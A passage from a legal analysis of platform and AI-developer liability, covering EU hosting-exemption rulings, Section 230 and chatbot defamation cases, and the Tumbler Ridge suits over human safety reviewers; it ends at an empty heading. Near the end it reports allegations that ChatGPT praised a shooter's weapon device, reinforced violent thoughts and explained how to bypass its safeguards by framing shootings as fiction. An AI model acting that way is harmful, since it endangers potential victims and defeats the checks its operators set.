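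The exemption mattered a great deal to Google because the Italian ban applies to both the advertiser and the owner of the site that carries the advertisement. The fine is at least €50,000 per infringement. Without the exemption, Google has few defences, fewer than a platform would have in a negligence case.

It is unclear how long the knowledge a platform gains from examining a channel lasts. Suppose Google examines a cookery channel in January, and in June the channel publishes a video that libels a restaurant owner. The formal ruling refers to platforms that examine a channel when they make or carry out an agreement, and contains no exception for later videos. But the judges reasoned that the examination reveals a channel's essential content, and the January examination could not have revealed the libel. A court that followed this reasoning would let Google use the exemption for the June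 video.

### *Coyote System*

A month before *AGCOM*, the Court of Justice considered a case involving Coyote System, which sells a navigation service that warns drivers about events on the road. A user who passes an accident or a police check presses an icon, and the service immediately sends the report to other users. Software merges overlapping reports and deletes those that enough users dispute. Coyote said it did not monitor what the reports contained.

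French law lets the authorities stop such services from passing on reports of certain police checks, including alcohol tests and searches for dangerous fugitives. Each ban covers a limited area and lasts no more than 12 hours. Coyote asked France's highest administrative court to annul the decree behind these bans, arguing in part that the bans would force it to monitor all its users' messages.

The Grand Chamber, a large panel that hears important cases, ruled on 16 June 2026. It had joined Coyote's case with one about age checks on pornographic websites, so the judgment is also known as *WebGroup Czech Republic*. The judges held that knowledge and control are independent, so a firm that controls what users submit cannot use the exemption, even if automation keeps it from knowing what they submitted.

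They also held that a firm exercises control if its algorithm goes beyond categorising and indexing information and determines, "in the interest of the operator or its service", whether, how and in what order the information appears. García Vidal (2026) notes in *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* that a firm that has fixed those conditions in advance exercises control even if it never steps in to promote, change or delete anything. The French court still has to decide whether this describes Coyote.

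The judges added that even if Coyote is a neutral host, France can ban it from passing on the reports. *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (ACA-Europe, 2026) explains that software could block the reports without Coyote having to read the messages. If Coyote is not neutral, the EU prohibition on general monitoring duties does not protect it, so a firm that loses the exemption because of its algorithm also loses this protection.

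Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Conventus Law's *The end of the hosting defence as we know it* presents it as largely ending the exemption for platforms that rank content. Dreyfus' *Online platform liability and algorithms* (2026) warns businesses that a platform may lose its protection if its algorithm decides what to publish, promote or demote. Matheson reads the ruling more narrowly and thinks a platform can still recommend videos based on users' preferences and keep the exemption, because the judges cited *YouTube and Cyando* without overruling it.

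The Advocate General's opinion in the case supports Matheson's interpretation. He thought a host keeps its status if its algorithm only indexes content and recommends some of it, without removing or hiding the rest. Coyote was different because it combined thousands of reports into a single picture of the traffic, in which no user's contribution was recognisable. He compared this to creating new information. On that reasoning, a navigation app could lose the exemption while a video site kept it.

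But the judges did not limit their ruling to services that merge users' reports. *YouTube and Cyando* is also less reassuring than it seems, because its passage on recommendations was about whether YouTube knew of specific illegal videos. Control alone is now enough to remove the exemption, so a platform also has to show that its recommendations do not amount to control.

Much may depend on the words "in the interest of the operator or its service". In an earlier case about Google's search engine, another Advocate General considered the engine neutral because it ranked pages by their relevance to the user's search, not by Google's interest in any particular site. A court could use the same distinction to treat a feed that shows the newest posts first as neutral, but not one designed to keep people watching advertisements. Most commercial feeds are designed to be both useful and profitable,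 and the judgment gives little guidance on how to classify them.

Moderation software also decides whether posts appear. If the unattended consumer-advice website's list of banned words is meant to catch threats and other illegal posts, Article 7 protects the website, and under *AGCOM* detection tools do not create an active role. If the list is meant to keep the discussion polite, the program might be setting the conditions for publication in the website's own interest. Huddleston's worry that *Anderson*, a ruling on recommendations, could also endanger filters therefore has some basis in Europe too.

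### How the two rulings affect incentives

*AGCOM* makes it legally riskier for a firm to look at users' material for commercial reasons, while *Coyote System* reduces the benefit of leaving everything to software. These effects work against each other when the firm decides whether to employ reviewers.

In the website model's original example, review doubled the website's expected liability to $400,000. Now suppose the website ranks posts with an algorithm, a court treats this as control, and the website pays for 10% of unreviewed harmful posts instead of 2%. Its expected liability without review rises to $1 million. If it still pays for 20% of the harmful posts that reviewers let through, review would save it $600,000 a year, or 60 cents per post before reviewers' wages. Review would reduce expected liability whenever the website had to pay for more than 4% of unreviewed harmful posts.

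If courts interpret *Coyote System* broadly, large platforms that rank content may lose the exemption whether or not they employ reviewers, which would give them more reason to employ them. A small forum that lists posts by date, by contrast, keeps the exemption for posts it leaves unread, but could lose it if the owner starts reading submissions to decide which authors should share the advertising income. If courts interpret *Coyote System* narrowly, large platforms would be in much the same position as the forum, and *AGCOM* would have a greater effect than *Coyote System*.

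### *Russmedia* and compulsory screening

The Court of Justice has gone further for one type of material, requiring firms to check it before they publish it. The case concerned Publi24, a Romanian classified advertising website run by Russmedia. An anonymous user posted an advertisement that falsely offered a woman's sexual services and gave her phone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, according to IDPC, Malta's data protection regulator, but other websites had already copied it. She sued Russmedia under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

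A host that removes an illegal item within an hour of learning about it normally keeps the exemption. But on 2 December 2025, the Grand Chamber held that the exemption did not protect Russmedia from this claim. It found that Russmedia was a "controller" of the personal data in the advertisement, meaning a party that helps decide why and how data are used, because Russmedia had set the parameters for displaying advertisements and its terms let it copy advertisements and pass them on to partners. The court also held that the directive could not interfere with the duties the GDPR gives controllers.

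*Data protection* (2025), a press release on the ruling from the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes these duties. Before publication, a marketplace must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, which under the GDPR includes information about someone's health or sex life. It must then verify that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent. If the advertiser cannot show this, the marketplace must refuse to publish, as Mondaq's *CJEU Russmedia platforms responsible for personal data in advertisements* explains. The marketplace must also take technical measures to limit copying.

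The marketplace may use "appropriate technical and organisational measures", so it need not employ people to read every advertisement. Software could identify advertisements for sexual services and ask for proof of identity. People would probably still have to handle doubtful cases, such as an advertisement for a support group that names its organiser and mentions an illness.

A marketplace might worry that it will lose the exemption for everything else if it does what *Russmedia* requires. To find sensitive data, it has to examine what each advertisement is about, and *AGCOM* treats some examinations as knowledge even when software does them. It also has to decide which advertisements may appear, which resembles control in *Coyote System*. If someone then sells counterfeit handbags on the site, the trademark owner could argue that the marketplace is not a neutral host because it screens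 its advertisements. If that argument succeeded, the marketplace would be liable for an unrelated wrong because it did what the law required.

Article 7 is the best answer to this worry because it covers measures a host takes to comply with EU law, which includes the GDPR. The trademark owner would need some other reason to call the marketplace active, since the DSA rules out relying "solely" on compulsory screening. *AGCOM* also helps the marketplace, because it distinguished Google's examination of its partners from the standard checks on all uploads. A check for sensitive data in every advertisement looks much more like a standard check.

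VISCHER argues that the hosting exemption survives *Russmedia*. A firm that helps decide how and why personal data are published has data protection duties, and being a host does not exempt it from them. Its protection against other claims still depends on whether it is neutral. Matheson also distinguishes *Russmedia* from the 2026 rulings, which changed who counts as a neutral host.

Some risk remains for individual items. If a person checking an advertisement for sensitive data notices that the handbag in the photograph is an obvious fake, the marketplace must promptly remove or reject the advertisement. Article 7 does not excuse the marketplace for knowingly leaving it up. The marketplace can limit this risk by having software check advertisements first and sending staff only those it flags, but staff will then notice fewer fakes.

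Which firms *Russmedia* covers is also unsettled. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025), by the legal writer Michael FitzGerald, describes three interpretations. The narrowest would limit the ruling to cases much like the original, which involved a deliberately harmful sexual advertisement. Another would apply it to online marketplaces in general. The broadest would apply it to any host whose users post about other people, because the judges relied on Russmedia having made its platform available and set its parameters, which nearly every platform does. Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer now at Stanford, thinks this reasoning effectively creates strict liability for any claim, including defamation, that a plaintiff can reframe as a data protection claim.

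The broadest interpretation would affect even the consumer-advice website. The magazine publisher could not rely on it, since the GDPR protects people, not companies. But if the post named the publisher's owner and accused her of fraud, she could complain that the website was processing inaccurate data about her. She would not have to show that anybody at the website knew about the post, so the website would gain no advantage by leaving posts unread.

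FitzGerald doubts that even the narrowest interpretation would spare platforms much work, because a marketplace cannot tell which advertisements are harmful sexual ones without screening all of them. The judges held that such screening is not the general monitoring that EU law forbids, but FitzGerald finds this conclusion hard to understand. Mondaq's *Toward a two tier liability regime for online platforms* predicts that the same reasoning will apply under the DSA. If it does, a marketplace that publishes advertisements without reviewing them will keep its exemption against trademark owners' claims but have no protection against claims by people whose phone numbers appear in false advertisements.

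## Human correction of AI-generated statements in defamation law

Section 230 and the European hosting exemption protect firms from liability for what other people write. When a chatbot invents an accusation, there may be no other author, because the user only asked a question and the firm's own software produced the words. If the firm already counts as the speaker, human review of the output cannot make it lose intermediary status, because it has none. But in American defamation law a plaintiff must still prove what the firm knew or how careful it was, and review can affect both.

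### Whether Section 230 covers AI output

Section 230 does not protect a firm that is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information at issue. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, concludes that a company cannot use it to defend what its chatbot creates, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*.

The main argument for Section 230 protection is that a model learns from other people's text and responds to a user's prompt. The law professor Jess Miers argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect ChatGPT, but has since told Reason that chatbots' output reflects their developers' own editorial framing, which makes the developers at least partial creators of it. Miers now favours a new immunity designed for AI. Another possibility is to treat the chatbot itself as the "other" provider, but the law professor Eugene Volokh objects that this would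 leave a libelled person with nobody to sue.

Whether Section 230 protects the operator of an AI system may depend on how the system produces its text. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley compare a system that only quotes existing web pages to a search engine. A federal appeals court held in *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016) that Section 230 protected Google for the snippets under its search results. The case for protection is weaker for a system that paraphrases several pages, because it can add a claim that appears on none of them. Quoting can also create a new falsehood, as when one system answered a question about what to do during a seizure by quoting a medical website's list of things not to do.

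A federal judge in California addressed AI-written text in *Bouck v. Meta*. Scammers had used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to sell shares in a Chinese company that turned out to be nearly worthless. Meta offers advertisers a tool called Advantage+ Creative, which rewrites their advertisements and generates new text. When a Reuters journalist used it to write an advertisement about "making 10% weekly returns", it added a promise of "steady weekly income with our proven system".

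On 24 March 2026, Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He regarded such language as "still the creation of Meta", even if a scammer's request had inspired it, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). On the same day, he applied Section 230 to a similar suit, *Suddeth v. Meta*, in which the plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms had promoted advertisements the scammers wrote.

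*Bouck* is weak authority. Seeborg had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, and Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes that the ruling does not bind other courts. In June, the plaintiffs lost because of the argument that had won them the first round. Seeborg reasoned that if Meta had made the false statements, this was really a securities fraud case, which a federal statute barred them from bringing under state law. Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) reports that a July ruling dismissed two similar suits on the same ground. Still, Volokh and Bambauer (2026) take the view in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not protect AI-generated content.

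### Automated review as an excuse

*Bouck* also raised the question of whether Meta could deny knowing about the fraud because software, not people, had checked the advertisements. The plaintiffs accused Meta of aiding the fraud, which required them to show that Meta actually knew about it. They argued that Meta found out when it reviewed the advertisements. Meta replied that its review process relied heavily on automated systems.

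Seeborg accepted that passing a routine review often does not prove knowledge, but he considered these advertisements ridiculous on their face. One used the image of a well-known Bank of America strategist to offer free stock tips in a WhatsApp group, and claimed daily returns three or four times what American shares earn in an average year. He wrote that "even a cursory look" would arouse suspicion, and that leaving the review to software did not allow Meta to claim ignorance.

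If other courts followed this reasoning, a firm would gain nothing by keeping people away from obviously unlawful material. Goldman criticises Seeborg for not explaining when a machine "knows" something or why using one amounts to willful blindness. The reasoning also does not help most defamation victims. A statement that a named accountant stole from a charity looks similar whether it is true or false, so neither a person nor a program could reject it at a glance.

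### The argument that correction creates evidence

Henderson and colleagues argued in 2023 that the law may discourage firms from using people to correct their models. The part of their argument about immunity has three steps:

1. Section 230 protects a firm only for information that comes from others.
2. Ratings that users give without the firm's direction may count as coming from others, but examples that the firm pays contractors to write are its own.
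3. A firm that corrects its model with its own examples is therefore more likely to count as the creator of the output.

They call this a conundrum because a firm that relies on its users for corrections is easier to manipulate. In 2016, users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to produce large amounts of abuse.

The third step is doubtful. Under the *Roommates.com* test, a firm loses protection by contributing to what makes the content unlawful. A contractor who trains a model not to fabricate accusations of crime has not contributed to a false accusation it later generates. The argument also matters only for systems that Section 230 would otherwise protect, and Henderson and colleagues think an uncorrected generative model often would not qualify. The risk is more realistic for a system that copies other people's text, because a firm that retrains it to write safer summaries may replace protected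 quotations with unprotected statements. Henderson and colleagues propose to solve this problem by reading Section 230(c)(2) broadly.

The part about liability applies to any firm without immunity:

1. A defamation plaintiff must prove fault, and a public figure must prove actual malice.
2. Software has no state of mind, so the plaintiff must find the necessary knowledge or recklessness in people.
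3. People who correct a model learn what kinds of false statements it makes, and their work leaves records.
4. A plaintiff can use those records to show that the firm knew its model could cause a particular kind of harm.
5. Correction therefore reduces the number of false statements but may make it easier to sue over the rest.

This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's point about companies that investigate their own employees, but Henderson and colleagues add two qualifications. Correcting a model may count as reasonable care, which defeats a claim of negligence. Courts might also accept general knowledge that a model makes false statements as sufficient, or apply willful blindness broadly. A developer would then gain little by not looking for false statements, since every developer already knows that models make them. Henderson and colleagues consider this question unsettled, although courts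 have generally required knowledge of, or willful blindness to, the falsity of a particular statement.

These qualifications shrink the penalty more than the paper acknowledges. If general knowledge that a system makes false statements is enough, firms have it with or without human feedback. If a plaintiff must prove that the firm knew of a particular falsehood, a worker who rates sample answers will rarely give the firm that knowledge, because the sample is unlikely to contain the accusation in the lawsuit. The penalty should therefore arise mainly when someone at the firm learns of a particular false accusation, tries to stop it, and fails.

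### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters hosts radio programmes about gun rights. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that a gun rights foundation had brought against Washington State's attorney general. The summary was accurate when Riehl pasted in passages from the complaint. When he gave only a link, ChatGPT responded that it could not open the link, but after repeated requests it produced a summary in which the foundation accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl sat on the foundation's board and confirmed within about 90 minutes that this was false.

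Walters sued OpenAI. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for the company without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) lists her three grounds: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no harm.

To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. He offered none, and argued instead that it was negligent to release ChatGPT at all when OpenAI knew it would make mistakes. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every error however careful it had been. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to prevent such errors led the industry, and Walters did not rebut this.

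Those efforts included fine-tuning with human feedback, which OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) listed among the steps the company had taken to reduce false output. Cason accepted the expert's conclusion that OpenAI had gone to "great lengths" to do so. Human correction of the model therefore helped OpenAI show that it had taken care, as the first of Henderson and colleagues' qualifications suggests it should.

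Cason also found that Walters was a public figure who could not prove actual malice. OpenAI had argued in its brief that nobody at the company wrote the answer, reviewed it or knew about it before Walters sued, and that having people check every answer before users saw it was not feasible. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes Cason's finding that there was no evidence "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" the answer would probably be false, and adds that the outcome gives other AI companies a reason to try to reduce errors.

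OpenAI benefited in *Walters v. OpenAI* because people had improved the model in general and because nobody had reviewed its answer about Walters. A firm that wanted the same outcome would pay people to rate samples during training and keep them from reviewing individual answers afterwards.

Disclaimers gave OpenAI protection that took even less effort. A line below the text box warned that ChatGPT might produce inaccurate information about people, and Cason counted such warnings in OpenAI's favour when deciding both what the output meant and whether OpenAI was at fault. Goldman observes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that such suits have no future if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. However, Riehl also knew the foundation well and did not believe the answer. Henderson and colleagues expect many users to dismiss such warnings as boilerplate, and they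 worry that firms will invest in warnings instead of accuracy.

Goldman also points out that OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which Cason judged it. Smaller developers might not be able to meet that standard. If leading developers all use human feedback, a plaintiff could cite its absence as evidence of negligence, so the ruling may pressure small firms to employ people to provide it.

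*Walters v. OpenAI* is too weak a case to support broad conclusions. Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the decision is one trial judge's view on unusual facts, and that it leaves open what happens when readers believe the output or the victim has warned the company. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has a more promising kind of claim. It sued Google in March 2025 over an AI-generated statement that the state's attorney general was suing the company, and it alleges that customers cancelled after reading the statement.

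OpenAI's evidence of care also took a long time to help. The court refused to dismiss the case in January 2024, so the company had to go through discovery, where each side must hand over evidence, before it won.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

The conservative activist Robby Starbuck warned Google repeatedly before it produced the statements he sued over. In December 2023 he complained on X that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. A Google employee, Carla Sonnenberg, contacted him the same day. In February 2024 she told him she had been unable to help and had resigned. Google merged Bard into Gemini that month. Starbuck then wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

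According to Starbuck, Google's AI made 22 false statements about him between 14 August and 17 October 2025, including that someone had accused him of raping a minor and that he had shot a man in the leg.

Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* on 24 July 2026. Google had argued that Starbuck failed to properly allege publication, actual malice and damages. It did not raise Section 230, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output could be defamatory, so the ruling does not settle either issue.

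It also does not establish that Google did anything wrong. A complaint in Delaware survives if success is possible, even if it is not probable. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters and did not know whether they mentioned any of the 22 statements. She also refused to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of what users had seen.

The most important part of the ruling for human oversight concerns actual malice. A plaintiff suing an organisation must eventually show that the people responsible for the publication had that state of mind. This rule comes from *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the newspaper's files contained articles that contradicted an advertisement it had printed. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove actual malice, which depended on what the people responsible for the advertisement knew.

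Responsibility for a chatbot's answer is harder to assign. Adams noted that there is little case law on this and declined to rule out that Google's lawyers were among those responsible, since managing an AI system is a team effort. She thought it possible that Starbuck's letters had identified the same 22 statements and reached the responsible people, who could have stopped the output but did nothing. That would be evidence of malice. In *Walters*, by contrast, nobody had warned OpenAI.

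Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI produced an admission of "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google argued that manipulative prompts had produced this admission. Adams described the theory as "sensational" but would not disregard it before discovery. The admission seems weak as evidence, because a model can generate a false account of its own design as easily as a false accusation of a crime. If courts accepted such admissions, a firm could not protect itself by keeping employees away from the output.

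On Starbuck's account, Google's problem is that it failed to fix the output, so ignoring him from the start would not have helped. Google would still have received his posts and letters, and Adams noted that courts can infer malice from a refusal to retract a false statement. Even so, a cautious company might conclude from Sonnenberg's story that employees should not answer people like Starbuck, because the employees' emails can end up in a complaint.

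### One accusation, four designs

Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the treasurer of a local sports club, a private person, stole the club's money. In a second case, it says that a state governor stole from a campaign fund. Assume that Section 230 does not apply, the user believes the accusation, and both victims can prove that it is false and cost them money. The table shows the level of fault that each victim would still have to prove.

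| Design | The treasurer must prove | The governor must prove |
|---|---|---|
| No human involvement | The firm was careless in designing or testing the chatbot | Someone responsible knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it |
| Correction after notice | The firm responded carelessly to the complaint, or was careless earlier | Someone responsible knew or seriously doubted it, and let the chatbot repeat it |
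| Human feedback in training | The training was careless despite the feedback | Someone responsible knew of this accusation, not just this type of error |
| Pre-approval | The reviewer, or the firm's review process, was careless | The reviewer approved it despite knowing it was false or seriously doubting it |

If no human was involved, the treasurer has a reasonable chance of winning. Walters failed to show what other developers do, but a better-prepared plaintiff could call an expert to testify that other developers use human feedback. The governor has very little chance, because the Supreme Court has held that a publisher must have had serious doubts about the truth and that failing to investigate is not reckless in itself. Nobody at the firm could have doubted an accusation they never saw. The governor would need something like Starbuck's claim that the firm designed its system to defame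 him.

A complaint is more legally damaging to an AI company than to a newspaper. It usually reaches a newspaper after the article has appeared, too late to show what the editors knew when they printed it. But a chatbot may repeat the accusation to another user after the company receives the complaint. Each new answer is a new publication, so the complaint can show what the company knew at the time.

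Suppose an employee investigates the complaint, finds that the accusation is baseless, and adds a filter to block it. A week later, the chatbot repeats the accusation in different words. The treasurer could argue that the firm should have tested the filter better. The governor could use the employee's findings to prove that the firm knew the accusation was false, but the filter would be evidence that the firm was trying to block it. The governor's case would be much stronger if the employee had seen the filter fail and done nothing more.

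If the firm had left the complaint unread, the governor would have no findings to use, but deliberate ignorance is also risky. Henderson and colleagues cite *Collins v. Waters* (2023), a California case in which a politician kept accusing an opponent of a dishonourable discharge after he showed her an official document to the contrary. The court held that her failure to check the document could support a finding of actual malice. An AI company that ignored clear proof from the governor might face the same argument.

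Human feedback in training creates less risk. The firm's records may show that raters marked down hundreds of answers that invented crimes, but not that anyone saw the accusation against the governor. These records are like the articles in the *New York Times*'s files, except that they do not mention the governor at all. The treasurer could use the records to argue that the firm knew about a serious problem and did too little. The firm would use them to show how much it had done about the problem, an argument that succeeded for OpenAI.

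Pre-approval is impractical for live chat but possible for an AI-written news summary. Having a reviewer approve the summary gives the governor an identifiable person whose state of mind a court can examine. An honest mistake by the reviewer, even a careless one, is not actual malice. But if the reviewer told a colleague "this looks made up" before approving the summary, that message could decide the case.

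The website model shows why this matters more for public figures. Suppose that, without human review, an AI news service would publish 1,000 false accusations against public figures in a year, and they could prove malice in only one case. If reviewers catch 80%, 200 accusations remain, and review raises the firm's expected liability if plaintiffs can prove malice in more than one of them. If the accusations were instead against private people, who could prove negligence in 100 of the 1,000 cases without review, then review would raise expected liability only if they could prove negligence in more than 100 of the remaining 200.

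A private person, like the governor, may have to prove actual malice. OpenAI pointed out in its brief that if the subject is of public concern, even a private plaintiff must do so to recover punitive damages or damages presumed without proof of loss. A treasurer who cannot show an actual loss, financial or otherwise, may therefore need to prove what a reviewer knew to recover damages.

### German rulings on automated statements

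German courts have also considered a firm's duties when its software produces a statement that no employee has seen. In 2013 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled on Google's autocomplete function, which had suggested the words "Scientology" and "fraud" alongside a businessman's name. The court treated the suggestions as Google's own content because its software had produced them. But it held that Google did not have to check them in advance and was liable only if it failed to act once it knew of a violation.

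A regional court in Kiel was stricter in 2024. A business information website had used software to compile company records, and the software wrongly reported that a company faced deletion from the commercial register for lack of assets. The operator argued that it had played no part in the automated process, but the court held it directly responsible because it had chosen to use the software to answer users' queries. The Munich court's 2026 decision on Google's AI Overviews also treated control over the system as enough for direct responsibility.

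These courts did not need to examine a reviewer's state of mind, partly because of the remedy sought. A person who asks a German court only for an order to stop a false statement does not have to prove intent or negligence, so evidence that an employee approved the statement adds little. A claim for damages generally requires fault, so a reviewer's carelessness could still matter there.

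## Safety reviewers and the duty to act on what they find

Chatbot companies also have people read private conversations for signs that a user may hurt someone. If a reviewer spots a danger and the user later attacks somebody, the victims can sue over how the company responded, whether or not the chatbot published anything false.

### How a reviewer's opinion becomes evidence

Suppose a chatbot user describes an attack on a school. Software flags the conversation and sends it to an employee, who has to work out whether the user is planning violence, writing a thriller or just angry. The employee writes "credible threat, recommend calling the police" in the case file. A manager disagrees and closes the account without calling the police, and months later the user attacks the school.

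To win a negligence case, the victims must prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused foreseeable harm. The case file shows that somebody at the company foresaw an attack and that an obvious precaution was available. It also shows how long the company had to take that precaution.

A software flag alone is weaker evidence that an attack was foreseeable, because the company can reply that its software flags thousands of conversations and nearly all are harmless. That reply is harder to make when an employee has read the conversation and ruled out the innocent explanations. But negligence also covers what a company should have known, unlike the actual malice that public figures must prove in defamation. Victims can therefore argue that a careful company would have noticed a danger its reviewers missed.

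### When the law requires action

Foreseeing harm does not by itself create a duty to prevent it. Under section 315 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, nobody has to control another person's behaviour or protect that person's potential victims unless they have a special relationship with one or the other. A hotel has such a relationship with its guests, but a passenger who overhears a murder plot on a train can generally stay silent.

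The best-known special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and about two months later he killed her. The Supreme Court of California held that therapists who realise, or should realise, that a patient is dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. But it held that the campus police, who also knew about the threat, owed the woman no such duty because they had no special relationship with her or the student.

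California's legislature later narrowed this duty. A psychotherapist there is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

Courts have been reluctant to find a special relationship between websites and their users. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying heroin laced with fentanyl from someone he had met on a social network. The Ninth Circuit held that the network owed him no duty of care.

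Someone with no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under section 323 of the Restatement, a person who undertakes to protect somebody and does it carelessly is liable for physical harm if the carelessness increased the risk, or if the other person came to harm by relying on the help. Section 324A extends this liability to harm suffered by third parties whom the work should have protected. It also makes the helper liable if they had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the victim.

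For example, a volunteer lifeguard who falls asleep might be liable to a swimmer who went into the water only because they saw someone in the lifeguard's chair. If the swimmer never noticed the chair and the beach would otherwise have had no lifeguard, the swimmer was no worse off than if the volunteer had not been there, and neither section would normally apply.

This gives reviewers' employers some protection. If a company reads conversations and misses a threat, everyone may be as safe as they would have been without any review.

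### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that the company's automated system had detected Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether the account broke the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI said it closed the account but did not refer it because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". After the shooting, the company found that she had opened a second account, which its system for catching repeat violators had missed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised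 to the community for not alerting the police.

Victims and their families began suing OpenAI in March 2026, and seven suits reached a federal court in San Francisco in April. One, *M.G. v. OpenAI* (No. 3:26-cv-03704), concerns a 12-year-old girl whom Van Rootselaar severely injured. Her complaint alleges that the software flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team urged managers to notify the authorities, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI's leaders refused because they feared setting a precedent for reporting other users.

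Thirty more suits followed on 2 September. They allege that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, or someone under him overruled the reviewers, and that Altman ratified the decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and said that public relations played no part.

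Kwon's statement and O'Leary's letter do not establish whether any reviewer recommended calling the police. If the reviewers agreed that the account fell below OpenAI's threshold, the plaintiffs must show that the threshold, or the way the reviewers applied it, was unreasonable. If managers overruled the reviewers, the plaintiffs can use the judgment of OpenAI's own specialists against the company.

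On 21 September the government of British Columbia also sued, asserting that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police force, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*). The province will have to prove that claim, which may be difficult because eight months passed between the closure of the account and the attack. A court would need to know what the police would have done with a report in June 2025 and whether their actions would still have made a difference in February.

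### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI first argued that the suits belong in Canada. In its motion of 2 September, it pointed out that the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, as is much of the evidence on causation, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). In later motions, it added that British Columbia's courts are best placed to judge the province's own law on matters such as firearms and mental-health treatment, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the account worked in California, so OpenAI's use of human reviewers also gives them an argument about which court should hear the case.

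In November, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits. Its main arguments were that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it does books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued that *Tarasoff* should apply because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist". That answer seems too narrow, because a special relationship does not always require a licence. But unlike a therapist, who meets a patient repeatedly and makes a professional assessment, OpenAI's reviewers were reading a stranger's messages. And if Van Rootselaar never identified a target, even a licensed therapist in California might not have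 been liable. According to *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026), no court has applied this duty to an AI company.

The rules on undertakings may not help the plaintiffs much either. OpenAI did undertake to look for dangerous users, but closing Van Rootselaar's account probably left the public no worse off than if nobody had read her messages. The plaintiffs would have to show that the closure made her more dangerous, or that somebody relied on OpenAI's screening. OpenAI said publicly in April 2026 that it notifies the police of imminent and credible risks, but nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have relied on that statement in February.

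The April complaints also make a claim that does not depend on the reviewers, that GPT-4o, the model Van Rootselaar used, was a defective product that reinforced violent thoughts instead of challenging them. If OpenAI's product increased the danger, the victims may not need to show a special relationship, because people generally owe a duty of care when they create a risk themselves. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction.

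The latest ruling, on 3 December, concerned only whether the public may see the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that they be released on 8 December, except for passages about making weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law and an American law that restricts the disclosure of electronic communications, but Corley found that it had not shown that the American law applies to ChatGPT. She called the chatbot's responses "a central issue in these cases". OpenAI's motion to dismiss was still pending on 5 December.

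The conversations may matter more to a jury than the reviewers' opinions, since jurors can decide for themselves how alarming the conversations are. The conversations would exist even if nobody at OpenAI had read them.

### The new referral policy

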